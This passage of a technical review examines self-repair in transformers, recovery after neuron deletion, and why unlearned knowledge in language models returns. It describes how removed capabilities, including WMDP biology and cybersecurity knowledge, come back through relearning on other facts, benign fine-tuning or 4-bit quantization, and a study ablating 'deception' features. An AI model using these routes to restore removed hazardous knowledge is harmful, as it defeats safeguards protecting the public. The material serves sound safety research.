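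Rushing and Nanda prefer an explanation called iterative inference. On this view, the residual stream holds a rough guess at the next token, and each layer adjusts that guess to reduce the remaining error. Several heads can correct the same error, and the first to do so leaves less for the others. If a researcher ablates that head, the error remains for the next capable head to correct.

Some evidence supports this. Backup name movers also move names in ordinary text, not only when the name movers have been disabled. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began moving names. And when they fed one head in GPT-2 Medium its own output, it contributed less, as though what it normally adds were already there.

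But the explanation cannot be general. Rushing and Nanda note that two common types of head do not seem to benefit from repair: previous-token heads, which pass along information about the previous token, and induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text.

Some self-repair is a side effect of components that serve another purpose. LayerNorm, for example, keeps the residual stream at a manageable size, and this rescaling can also compensate for an ablation. Ablation also puts a network into states that no input could produce, and some of its responses in those states may mean very little.

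A network might keep counterweights, the components that work against its own answer, because they prevent it from becoming overconfident. McGrath and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the late MLP layers but did not test it. If this is right, much of the apparent repair after an ablation happens because these components oppose the answer less once the ablation has weakened it.

The iterative inference and counterweight explanations are compatible. A head that does less when the job is already done will show a negative slope on Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale, and its importance will grow in Gong and colleagues' measurements when the earlier head is removed. The evidence fits this combined explanation better than the idea that some heads stay inactive until another head is removed.

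### How prediction 1 fares

The test for prediction 1 was whether ablating a component together with its backups does more damage than ablating each one separately does in total. Gong and colleagues found that ablating the name movers and the eight backups in the indirect-object circuit together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects, so this circuit meets the test.

However, anti-erasure would pass the same test. In the earlier example, P adds 1 to a logit and N subtracts 0.7. Ablating P lowers the logit by 0.3, and ablating N alone raises it by 0.7, so the separate effects add up to a gain of 0.4. Ablating both lowers the logit by 0.3. The joint damage therefore exceeds the sum of the separate effects, although P has no backup.

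A stricter test is whether removing the second component causes a larger loss once the first is gone. It does not for N, where the loss is 0.3 either way. In GPT-2 Small, ablating a backup causes an average loss of 0.047 when the name movers are present and 0.104 when they are gone. By this test they are genuine backups, though they are more like deputies who already share some of the work than successors who wait for a vacancy.

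The eight documented backups are also only part of the reason the removal fails. Holding all eight at their ordinary outputs lowered the margin by 0.57, about a quarter of the 2.24 that the network had restored. Even if a developer found and deleted every one of them, the suppressors would still counteract the signal less as it weakened, and LayerNorm would still add a small boost.

The prediction is more accurate about where removal succeeds. Backups protect less when they share a source with what they back up, and the name movers and their backups both rely on information about the names from earlier heads. When Gong and colleagues ablated one group of those earlier heads, the margin fell by 1.31. Ablating another group, the circuit's induction heads, lowered it by 1.34. Each drop was more than four times the drop from ablating the name movers, which had seemed the obvious target because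 of their direct contribution. Deleting induction heads could do wide damage, though, because they continue repeated patterns in all kinds of text.

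## How a function moves when training resumes

A frozen network can compensate for a deletion only with the weights it already has. Further training can restore a lost function in neurons that never performed it. The training may have reconnected surviving parts of the original mechanism, or it may have taught the function again from scratch. Only the first would mean that the deletion was incomplete.

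### Deleting half of the neurons

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tracked where a concept goes after a network loses the neurons most associated with it. They trained DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million weights, to find the names of people, places and organizations in text. They ranked its neurons by the size of the difference between their average activation on place names and their average on other words. They then set the weights of the top half to zero and trained the model again on the same labeled text.

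They scored the model by F1, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of the real names it finds. A perfect model scores 1. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Stage | F1 on all names | F1 on place names |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0.937 | 0.959 |
| After deletion | 0.034 | 0.049 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.941 |
| After 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.955 |

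The concept also moved to earlier layers. Before the deletion, the last layer, layer 6, had the largest share of the neurons associated with place names, at 22%. After retraining, its share was 9%, and layer 4 had the largest share, up from 14% to 20%. The deletion itself explains some of this shift, because it left the last layer with only the neurons that had responded least to place names.

Lo and colleagues suggest that some neurons were "primed" to take over because they already represented a similar concept. They listed the five words that activated each neuron most, before and after, and measured how close the two lists were in meaning. In DistilBERT, the two lists tended to be similar for neurons that took up place names. One neuron had responded to "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Thoroughbred", among other words. After two epochs its list included "Maltese" and "Damascus", and after eight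 epochs "Bronze" was back alongside "Maltese", so the neuron was serving both its old function and its new one.

However, Lo and colleagues say the link is unclear, and some of their results are evidence against it. One of the neurons that responded most to place names after retraining had previously responded to surnames, a related concept, but another had responded mostly to numbers. When they deleted the neurons for people's names instead, the two layers most associated with those names after retraining had the lowest average similarity (0.11 and 0.04, where 1 means identical). In DistilGPT2, another small model, most neurons had similar lists before and after, whether or not they had come to respond to place names.

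### Random deletion did more damage

Lo and colleagues also deleted a random half of DistilGPT2's neurons, to check that the neurons at the top of their ranking were special.

| DistilGPT2, F1 on all names | Top-ranked half deleted | Random half deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After deletion | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs of retraining | 0.507 | 0.453 |

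The random deletion did more than four times as much damage as the ranked one. Lo and colleagues say they expected this because random neurons probably hold no coherent concept that matters for the task, but that is a reason to expect less damage. A likelier explanation is that the ranking selected neurons whose activity differs on place names, while the model's answers depended mostly on other neurons. If so, the quick recovery after the ranked deletion shows little, because most of the function was never lost.

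DistilBERT did lose the function, but Lo and colleagues don't report deleting random neurons from it for comparison, and losing any half of its neurons might have wrecked the model. Its score on all names fell about as much as its score on place names, so the deletion was hardly specific to places.

The recovery was also not especially fast. DistilBERT originally learned the task in three epochs. After the deletion, two epochs on the same data brought it to a slightly lower score, roughly what would be expected if it were learning the task from scratch.

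### Controls that separate reuse from new learning

A simple control is to take the same network with the same neurons missing, reset its remaining weights to random values, and retrain it the same way. If it recovers just as fast, the surviving weights contributed nothing. *PruneForget* (2026) includes this comparison for image classifiers, and the networks with reset weights were harder to train.

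For language models, using a model with reset weights as the control makes reuse look more important than it is. Resetting the weights erases the model's English along with its knowledge of place names, so it would recover slowly even if reuse didn't matter. A better control is a model that was never taught the place names but goes through the same deletion and retraining, since it keeps its general knowledge.

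In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) avoided the problem by using a task that networks can't learn quickly from scratch. The input is a string of 24 bits. Six of them are switches, each assigned to three of the other 18 bits. When one switch is on, the network has to determine whether its three bits contain an odd or even number of ones. When three switches are on, it has to do the same for their nine bits combined.

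Networks seem to learn the long problems by combining the short ones. In a harder version of the task, none of 40 networks learned the long problem when trained only on two billion examples of it, but 27 of 40 learned it when the training also included the short problems.

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of problems, A and B, each with its own three switches. They deleted the neurons that mattered least for A's long problem, then trained the networks on that problem alone for 1,000 steps. That is too few to learn it from scratch, so any recovery had to come from what the remaining neurons had already learned. The networks recovered even after fairly heavy deletion. They could often recover part of B too, although Michaud and colleagues had deleted as many neurons as A could do without.

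### Why skills are hard to cut out

Training rarely keeps each skill in its own neurons, because doing so usually doesn't lower the loss. In the networks that Michaud and colleagues trained, some neurons mattered for most of the problems in both families. A network with more features to represent than neurons also has to spread each feature over several neurons and use each neuron for several features.

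The skills were more entangled in some networks than in others, depending on the random starting point of training. In some networks, deleting everything A did not need removed B permanently. Michaud and colleagues could also separate the two skills by training on A for another 10,000 steps with a penalty that pushes the weights of whole neurons toward zero. After that, they could not recover B, no matter how many neurons they deleted.

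They found a similar lack of separation in Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. They deleted half of its MLP neurons and a fifth of the numbers in its residual stream, choosing either at random or by which mattered least for predicting Python code. Deleting the least important ones did less damage at first. But after 5,365 steps of retraining on Python, the loss was about 1.3 in both cases, the same as in the original model. So the model has no separate set of Python neurons, or at least their scoring method did not find one. They did not test whether the model had lost any other skills.

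Larger models may separate their abilities more clearly. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, tested six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they disabled the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain but by only 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The much smaller GPT-2 separated language from reasoning, but not the three kinds of reasoning from each other.

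This is a good reason not to assume that results from tiny models carry over. But removing virology while keeping the rest of biology requires a much finer separation than the one between language and physical reasoning. Han and colleagues also did not retrain their models, so their results don't show whether the lost skills would have come back.

### Whether the function returns to the same place

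In *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, Miao and Dobs (2025) compared deleting units once with keeping them switched off. Their network recognized 1,714 people's faces and 423 kinds of objects. They identified the 20% of units in one late layer that mattered most for each task. Deleting the face units reduced accuracy on faces from 92.5% to 30.5%.

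Retraining on faces fully restored performance on faces, even when the face units stayed off. When the face and object units both stayed off, retraining on the two tasks restored performance on each. A task stayed impaired only if the retraining left it out.

Deleting units only at the start of retraining is like arresting a leader but leaving the post open, while keeping the units off throughout is like abolishing the post. When Miao and Dobs deleted the object units only at the start, object recognition largely returned to them. Deleting the same units again after retraining impaired object recognition about as much as the first deletion had. Face recognition returned to its original units more fully when the network had to relearn both tasks at once, perhaps because competition between the tasks left fewer units free.

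It is less clear where face recognition went when its units stayed off. Miao and Dobs think it did not take over the object units, because deleting those units still impaired object recognition as much as before. But a unit can serve both tasks, and they did not identify the new face units. The earlier layers kept everything they had learned about images, and the retraining included many faces, so the recovery could have involved both reuse and new learning.

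If training has corrupted a function but nobody has deleted any of its parts, the original parts can perform it again. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on sentences that end with the wrong name, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". The average margin for the right name fell from 3.55 to −11.06 in five epochs. After retraining on correct sentences, the original name movers copied the right name again, more strongly than before.

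Chhabra and colleagues also fine-tuned the intact model on correct sentences. This turned one of its backup heads into a regular name mover and raised the head's contribution from 0.4 to 1.8. Unlike self-repair, which lasts only as long as the damage does, training can give a backup head a regular role permanently, much as an organization promotes a deputy.

### Ten rounds of deletion and reteaching

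Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, tried to wear a behavior out by deleting it from DistilGPT-2 over and over. The behavior was deception in a narrow sense, namely giving a false answer when the prompt asks for one. Kapelko used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a layer's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each of the ten rounds had two steps:

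1. Delete up to 50 features that respond more to false statements than to true ones.
2. Train the model for up to five epochs on false statements only.

Measured deception fell sharply after each deletion and came back during each retraining, often to a higher level than before. Meanwhile, the model got worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity rose from about 41.5 to 56.5, which is roughly the difference between choosing among 41 equally likely tokens and choosing among 56.

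Kapelko concludes that deception is spread through the network and entangled with its other abilities. The experiment doesn't establish this, because every round taught the model to make false statements again. The model could have relearned the behavior each time even if every deletion had been complete. The deception score also measures how features respond to false statements, not how often the model makes them.

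Kapelko acknowledges that the study lacks a control that deletes random features. Without one, it isn't clear that the chosen features had much to do with deception. The cause of the rise in perplexity is also unclear, since most of the rise happened during retraining and not at the deletions. Repeatedly training a small model on only a thousand false statements could make it worse at ordinary text even without deletions.

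The study shows that a list of features to delete quickly goes out of date. Kapelko at first blocked the same features in every round, but perplexity reached 120 after the first retraining, apparently because it had changed what the features represented.

### Deletion in larger models

Nobody seems to have repeated Lo and colleagues' experiment on a large model. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Distance Is Not Enough*, using models of 1 to 14 billion weights and a never-taught model for comparison. In the smallest model, they deleted the 3% of MLP weights that seemed to matter most for a set of invented profiles and least for the material to keep, then retrained the model on both. The scores below measure how much of the unwanted text a model can complete on its own, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

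| Epochs of retraining | Never-taught model | Model with weights deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.068 | 0.120 |
| 5 | 0.126 | 0.318 |
| 10 | 0.365 | 0.752 |

Both models started at the same level, but the treated one relearned faster. It passed 0.365 sometime after its fifth epoch, so it needed between half and all of the training that the never-taught model needed, and probably close to half. The weights that Chen and colleagues left alone must therefore have kept some trace of the profiles. This supports prediction 2, though the advantage is modest. The never-taught model is not quite an ideal control, because it had no weights deleted. But the deletion also damaged the treated model's general performance, which makes its faster relearning more striking.

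Much less of the capability comes back when the retraining leaves out the deleted material. In a model with 14 billion weights, a similar deletion lowered the score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, and after one epoch of training on other material the score was 41.7%. However, the deletion also lowered the score on a test of general knowledge from 78.8% to 66.8%.

A function can also return in weights added after the deletion. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes tests on six image generators that had lost the ability to imitate Van Gogh, one of them because neurons had been deleted. The researchers froze each generator's existing weights, added a small set of new ones and trained only those on images in Van Gogh's style. After 100 training steps, the style had mostly returned in five of the six,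 including the one with deleted neurons. The tests didn't include a generator that had never learned the style, so they can't show whether the new weights reactivated the original mechanism or just learned the style from the images.

Some deletions do resist retraining, but they can also destroy the network's other capabilities. According to *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026), deleting the 10% of neurons with the largest weights reduced two image classifiers to about 10% accuracy, which is no better than guessing among ten categories. Twenty epochs of retraining did not help, whereas the classifiers recovered from the deletion of any other group of neurons. Deleting the high-weight neurons is therefore no use for removing a single capability.

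## Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Researchers who delete neurons choose which ones to remove, but in unlearning, gradient descent determines how the network changes. Blocking the path from the knowledge to the output lowers the loss as much as destroying the knowledge would, and often requires a smaller change to the weights.

### Three unlearning objectives

Lee and colleagues tested three common methods. The simplest is gradient difference:

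loss = −L_forget + L_retain

Here L_forget and L_retain are the ordinary prediction losses on the two sets. Because of the minus sign, training makes the model worse at predicting forget-set text, with no limit on how much worse.

Maximum entropy does set a limit:

loss = L_uniform + L_retain

L_uniform measures how far the model's predictions on forget-set text are from giving every token the same probability. It is zero when the predictions are equivalent to picking tokens uniformly at random.

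The difference shows up in the experiment with Korean as the forget set and English as the retain set. The model's loss on Korean text started at 3.47. Its vocabulary has roughly 256,000 tokens, so pure guessing would give a loss of about 12.45, the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size. Maximum entropy raised the loss to 12.4, while gradient difference raised it to 35.1, far worse than guessing, which means the model gave the right tokens almost no probability. It may have used retained knowledge of Korean to suppress those tokens, but a model that confidently predicts the same wrong token everywhere would also have a very high loss. Loss on English rose only slightly, from 4.94 to 4.99 under maximum entropy and to 5.08 under gradient difference.

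The third method, RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), works on the model's internal activations:

loss = ‖h − c·u‖² on forget-set text + α × ‖h − h₀‖² on retain-set text

Here h is the vector in the residual stream at a chosen layer, u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push h along u, h₀ is the original model's vector at the same point, and α weights the second term. On dangerous text, the later layers then receive a vector that contains little information about the text, so their output is close to a guess.

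These methods can work very fast. In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a 300-million-weight model on arithmetic for 1,000 steps, after which it got 87% of multiplication and division problems right. Ten steps of maximum entropy reduced that to 1.3%, while accuracy on addition and subtraction fell from 88% to 80%. Ten steps are unlikely to have removed everything the model learned in 1,000.

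### A gate in front of the knowledge

A toy network shows how such a quick change could work. Suppose it stores 100 facts, each a number kᵢ that is either +1 or −1, and one gate g multiplies them all:

output for fact i = g × kᵢ

The gate starts at 1. Unlearning trains all 100 outputs toward zero, with half the sum of their squares as the loss. Gradient descent moves each number in proportion to the slope of the loss:

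- slope for the gate: g × (k₁² + k₂² + … + k₁₀₀²) = 100
- slope for each fact: g² × kᵢ = +1 or −1

The first step moves the gate 100 times as far as it moves any fact, because the gate affects every output and each fact affects only one. With small steps, the quantity g² − (k₁² + … + k₁₀₀²) stays at its starting value of −99. When the gate reaches zero, the squares of the facts therefore add up to 99, which puts each fact at +0.995 or −0.995. All the outputs are then zero, even though the facts have shrunk by only half a percent.

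If we now retrain the network on the first fact alone until that output returns to its old value, the gate rises to 0.79. The other 99 outputs return to 78% of their old values, each with the right sign, although the retraining never included them. A network that had never been taught the facts would have an open gate and zeros in place of the facts, so training it on the first fact would teach it only that fact.

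Real networks spread knowledge across shared weights, and whatever blocks that knowledge may be spread out too. But if real unlearning resembles this toy example, an unlearned model should relearn the removed facts faster than a model that was never taught them, even when the two models' outputs are the same. Training on some of the removed facts should also bring back others.

### The same outputs from different weights

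Lee and colleagues tested the first of these expectations under ideal conditions. Unlearning methods aim for the outputs of a never-taught model, but usually nobody has such a model to copy. Lee and colleagues did, because their Korean experiment included one trained only on English. They trained the bilingual model, which was the same size (100 million weights), to reproduce its probabilities on text in both languages, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss:

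KL = Σ p(token) × log [ p(token) / q(token) ]

The sum is over all tokens in the vocabulary, where p is the never-taught model's probability and q is the copying model's. It is zero only if the two models assign the same probability to every token. It fell nearly to zero during training, so judging by its outputs on this text, the copying model had forgotten Korean.

Lee and colleagues then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, about 8 million tokens, at ten learning rates and compared the fastest recovery for each model. The copying model relearned Korean much faster than the never-taught model learned it, and the gap appeared at every learning rate. They report the result as curves and give no ratio of training steps.

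They also trained a third model, which started from random weights, to copy the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the never-taught model. So copying had not itself made the bilingual model a fast learner, and the head start must have come from the weights it had before. (Training a fresh network on another's outputs is distillation, which can serve as a removal method in its own right.)

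The copying model had read twice as much text as the never-taught model, which might have helped it learn any new language faster. The arithmetic version of the experiment largely avoids this problem because both models had trained for 1,000 steps, with extra English text replacing multiplication and division for the never-taught model. The copying model again relearned much faster. Practice at multiplication may have left it with some general aptitude for arithmetic as well as the skill itself, but a model that keeps either advantage does not meet the definition of erasure used here.

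The copying model's outputs also didn't quite match the never-taught model's, and some unusual prompt might have revealed the difference. Output tests would still be unreliable, since a developer who checked ordinary Korean text would have seen almost no difference. The result also limits what better objectives can achieve. If copying the never-taught model's actual outputs leaves a large head start in relearning, a method that only approximates those outputs is unlikely to do better. Models trained with gradient difference, maximum entropy or RMU also relearned quickly.

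### Bringing back facts by training on other facts

In 2024, Deeb and Roger devised a test that doesn't require pretraining a second large model that was never taught the facts, which nobody is likely to do just for comparison. They make a model unlearn a set of independent facts, retrain it on four fifths of them, and ask about the remaining fifth. The date of one historical event doesn't reveal the date of another, so if the model gets the remaining questions right, the answers must still have been in its weights. Such recovery is the second result the toy network leads us to expect.

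They used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and three sets of facts from pretraining: the dates of twentieth-century events, general exam questions, and WMDP questions filtered to remove overlap. In each case, the model retrained on 628 questions and then faced 157 others. Unlearning used plain text, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions. They summarized the results as a recovery rate:

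recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, the rate was at least 88% with every method tested, including gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. This slightly overstates the recovery because it counts correct guesses. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 53%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the model would have recovered about 80% of what it knew beyond guessing.

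Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain questions fell to 25%, the level of guessing. Retraining still brought back many of the removed dates, so protecting the retain set does not explain why so much of the removed knowledge survived.

Facts the model had learned more recently were easier to remove. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on invented birthdays and then unlearned them. Gradient difference and training on wrong answers kept the recovery rate below 35%, which is not far above guessing if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. Only RMU, as before, left most of the information recoverable. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes superficial changes to a model, which further training can easily reverse. Many unlearning benchmarks insert facts by fine-tuning and then remove them, so methods may look better on these benchmarks than they would on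 knowledge from pretraining.

A low score on this test would not prove erasure, because if the toy network had a separate gate for each fact, retraining on one fact would bring back only that fact. Deeb and Roger tried to create something like this. They taught a model random birthdays with the later half of its layers frozen, then froze the earlier half and unlearned some of the birthdays while protecting others. The information had to stay in the earlier layers, so the later layers had to block some people's birthdays and let others through. Accuracy fell to 35% on the removed birthdays, against 82% on the protected ones. Retraining on some of the removed birthdays brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%. So the test can detect fairly selective blocking, at least in this setup.

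The method is also no use for a skill such as programming, because nobody can split a skill into independent facts.

### Finding the edit and the knowledge behind it

RMU can block knowledge by changing only a small part of a model. The published RMU version of Zephyr-7B differs from the original only in layers 6, 7 and 8. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) ran both models on the same questions and replaced the unlearned model's residual stream after a chosen layer with the original's. Layers 1 to 5 are identical in the two models, so doing this after layer 6 has the same effect as restoring layer 6 alone.

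Accuracy on 100 of the WMDP biology questions then returned to the original model's level, even though the altered layers 7 and 8 still ran. Most of RMU's effect must therefore come from layer 6. Layers 7 and 8 can process biology almost normally when they receive a normal input.

Another method, ELM, had spread its effect more evenly over the layers it changed, and accuracy came back gradually as more of those layers returned to normal. A third, SimNPO, had altered the whole network. The model's accuracy reached the original level only when Sharma and Trivedi replaced the stream somewhere between layers 11 and 13.

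This shows where the edit was made but not fully where the knowledge is, because the original layer 6 may bring some of it back. Sharma and Trivedi therefore computed a correction from the unlearned model alone. This correction recovered part of the lost accuracy, so the unlearned model had kept at least some of the knowledge.

Knowledge can also reach the last layers and still not show in the output. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, explain how with the matrix W that turns the final hidden vector into logits. Suppose that moving the vector in some direction v adds the same amount to every logit. The probabilities depend only on differences between logits, so they don't change. The model could store the answer to a question as a position along v, and no output would ever reveal it. If the match is only approximate, they derive a limit on how much gets out:

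information about the answer in the output ≤ ε² × Var(μ)

Here ε measures how unequally v affects the logits, and μ is the average position along v for a given answer. The limit shrinks to zero as ε does, no matter how much information the hidden vector contains.

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested whether real models do this by training a replacement for W at each layer on part of the forget set, then using it to generate answers to the rest. On a question about the year of a party, drawn from a set of BBC news articles, a model unlearned with a method called NPO answered 2004, but the replacement at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. A single year is easy to guess, but they found substantial leakage across three benchmarks and several methods. These methods included RMU, although Li and colleagues' simple classifiers had found almost nothing in RMU's activations. Writing out an answer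 was a more sensitive test than picking one of four options.

A replacement decoder can also learn what the answers in a set usually look like, so some of its success may come from educated guessing. Training the same decoder on a model that was never taught those answers would show how much.

### Retraining on harmless text

Retraining can sometimes restore removed knowledge even when the text contains none of the removed facts. Researchers call this benign relearning, and many have assumed that it depends on the text's topic. For instance, a model that has unlearned a Harry Potter novel might recover knowledge of it after training on general facts about Harry Potter. Results on a benchmark called BLUR seemed to confirm this. Text on the same topic restored the most knowledge, text on a related topic restored less, and nonsense filler restored the least.

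In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found two flaws in that comparison. The sets of text differed in size, so one pass through a larger set gave the model more training steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a measurement at the end could miss the peak. When they trained the model for the same number of steps on every set and recorded the highest recovery, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. In the Harry Potter case, "Lorem ipsum" filler worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

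That last result calls for caution because the score measured how much the model's answers overlapped with the original model's. Overlap can increase merely because a damaged model has started writing normal sentences again.

Yoon and colleagues used a stricter measure in their main experiment. They tested a Llama 2 model that had learned about all 200 invented authors in the TOFU question benchmark and then unlearned ten of them. They checked whether it could again give a removed author's full name when asked who was born in a certain place on a certain date. Nobody can guess such a name, and they counted only exact matches.

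They compared two kinds of retraining. One used other questions about the removed authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other used questions of the same form as the test, asking for a full name, but about different authors. To measure similarity of form, they counted the single-character edits needed to turn one sentence into another:

similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer sentence)

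The questions about other authors had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors.

With all three unlearning methods, the form of the retraining text mattered more than its subject. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, which trains the model to predict the forget set badly, no amount of retraining on text about the removed authors brought their names back, even though that text contained the names. A few steps of retraining on questions asking for other authors' names restored them.

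As the toy network suggests, the model had probably learned to withhold a name whenever a question had a certain form, so practice at answering such questions unblocked all the names. Consistent with this, rewording the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning made the names harder to recover. It also sped up the forgetting and reduced the harm to the rest of the model.

However, the model had learned about these authors through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that knowledge learned this way is easier to remove. The form of the text may matter less for knowledge from pretraining. The topic of the text also sometimes helped.

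Developers can undo unlearning by accident through harmless fine-tuning. A company that adapts an unlearned model to answer customers' questions might restore some removed knowledge without collecting dangerous text.

### Recovery from rounding the weights

Unlearned knowledge can return without further training. Companies often save memory by rounding a model's weights to a few possible values, which is called quantization. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) quantized unlearned models in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*. With unlearning methods that protect the retain set, the models kept 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average at full precision, but 83% after rounding to 4 bits. One model that had unlearned the Harry Potter novels kept 13% of that knowledge before rounding and 89% after.

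Rounding brings in no new text, so the knowledge must have been in the weights. This makes it clearer evidence of suppression than relearning.

Zhang and colleagues explain the effect by how little unlearning changes the weights. Rounding to N bits works like this:

rounded weight = Δ × round(w / Δ), where Δ = (largest absolute weight) / 2^(N−1)

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8. With 4 bits, the possible values are 0.1 apart. If unlearning moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both round to 0.5, and the change is lost. With 8 bits, the possible values are 0.00625 apart, so the two weights stay different.

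Unlearning usually makes small changes to a model's weights because developers want to protect the rest of the model. The benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues list use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, compared with 0.0003 for pretraining Llama 3 8B. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the same explanation and notes that two weights less than half an interval apart have a good chance of rounding to the same value.

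This is probably not the whole explanation. A weight that moves by 0.02 has about an 80% chance of rounding to the same value as before and a 20% chance of jumping by 0.1, so the average change over many weights is still 0.02. Rounding therefore preserves the average size of the edit but destroys its precise pattern. The capability's recovery suggests that the block depended on that pattern.

Recovery also depends on which weights are rounded and how. In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) studied models whose unlearning took place in a small set of added weights. Rounding the added weights to 4 bits raised accuracy on the forget set from 2.8% to 26.2% after gradient ascent, and from 0.8% to 15.1% after gradient difference. Accuracy on the retain set hardly changed. But when they merged the added weights into the main model before rounding everything to 4 bits, the knowledge did not come back.

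Their data don't support their other conclusion, that 8-bit rounding is harmless. After 8-bit rounding, every method they tested scored exactly zero on the forget set, including one that had failed to unlearn and scored 63.6% before rounding. Harmless rounding would have left that score about the same, so their version of 8-bit rounding may have broken the models.

Larger changes to the weights should survive rounding better but do more damage. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate and limited the changes to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. This helped, though the results depended heavily on the exact settings. Khan and Sohel trained a model so that the unwanted knowledge would stay removed even after rounding. Its accuracy on the forget set stayed near 4% at 4 bits, but its accuracy on the retain set fell from about 52% to 4.5%. This hardly counts as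 successful unlearning, because the model also lost nearly all the knowledge it was meant to keep.

### Moving the edit to less common directions

If ordinary unlearning makes the easiest change, a developer could try to force a different one. Two methods from 2026 do this by controlling which directions in the model's activations the edit uses.

The activations in a layer vary much more in some directions than in others. Principal component analysis finds the direction with the most variation, then the direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. The first few, called the dominant components, mostly reflect things that many texts have in common, while the many minor components after them reflect details that only some texts share.

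*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much unlearning changed each component of Llama 3.1's activations, and how much of that change was reversed by retraining. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change in those components, but much less of the change in the minor ones.

This follows from how gradient descent updates weights. The update to a weight is proportional to the activation that passes through it, so directions with large activations change fastest, both in unlearning and in relearning. With a simplified model of training, Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula:

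share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

Here σ² is the variance in a given direction, T is the number of retraining steps, and c is a constant. Suppose c × σ² is 0.1 for a dominant component and 0.001 for a minor one. After 50 steps, retraining has reversed 99% of the change in the dominant component but only 5% in the minor one. By this formula, the minor component would take about 5,000 steps to recover as much. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that it might never recover fully, because different training examples push it in different directions and these pushes mostly cancel out.

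Their method, Minor Component Unlearning, subtracts the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. They tested it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which penalizes MLP outputs that still point in the same direction as the original outputs. They also combined it with an earlier technique, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), which removes dominant directions from each weight update. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions under Deeb and Roger's test, along with results on a test of general knowledge.

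| Method | Before retraining | After retraining | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking + minor components | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

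With RMU, the new method lowered the score after retraining by only a fraction of a point, and general knowledge fell as well. CIR made the biggest difference, and adding the new method to it lowered the score by another 5.6 points. Overall, the results still support the geometric explanation, because CIR also avoids dominant directions.

Xiao and colleagues emphasize the gap between the scores before and after retraining, which shrank from 17.0 to 5.7 points when they added their method to CIR. Half of that reduction comes from a higher score before retraining, 25.9% instead of 20.2%. The higher score may still be an improvement, because 20.2% is below the 25% expected from guessing, and a model that scores below chance may be using retained knowledge to avoid correct answers.

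A control experiment gives better evidence that the choice of directions matters. Instead of the dominant directions, Xiao and colleagues subtracted either 32 from the middle of the ranking or 32 random ones. The score after retraining was 36.9% with the middle directions and 37.6% with the random ones, about the same as with CIR alone. Subtracting the dominant directions brought it down to 31.6%.

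But the method can be fragile. On the biology questions, subtracting 2 dominant directions instead of 8 raised the score after retraining from 26.4% to 36.7%, which is worse than not using the method. Xiao and colleagues tested it mainly against retraining and did not check whether it survives rounding.

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) reach a similar diagnosis from the weights in *RepSelect*. They fine-tuned a model on dangerous biology for 50 steps and measured which directions changed most. The 50 most dominant directions they analyzed received 34% of the change. Four standard unlearning methods put 33% to 41% of their changes into the same 50 directions, so retraining acts on the same directions as unlearning. Those directions also accounted for 36% of the variation on harmless text and corresponded to words such as "virus" and "the". Editing them therefore damages the model's general abilities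 and removes little that is specific to dangerous biology.

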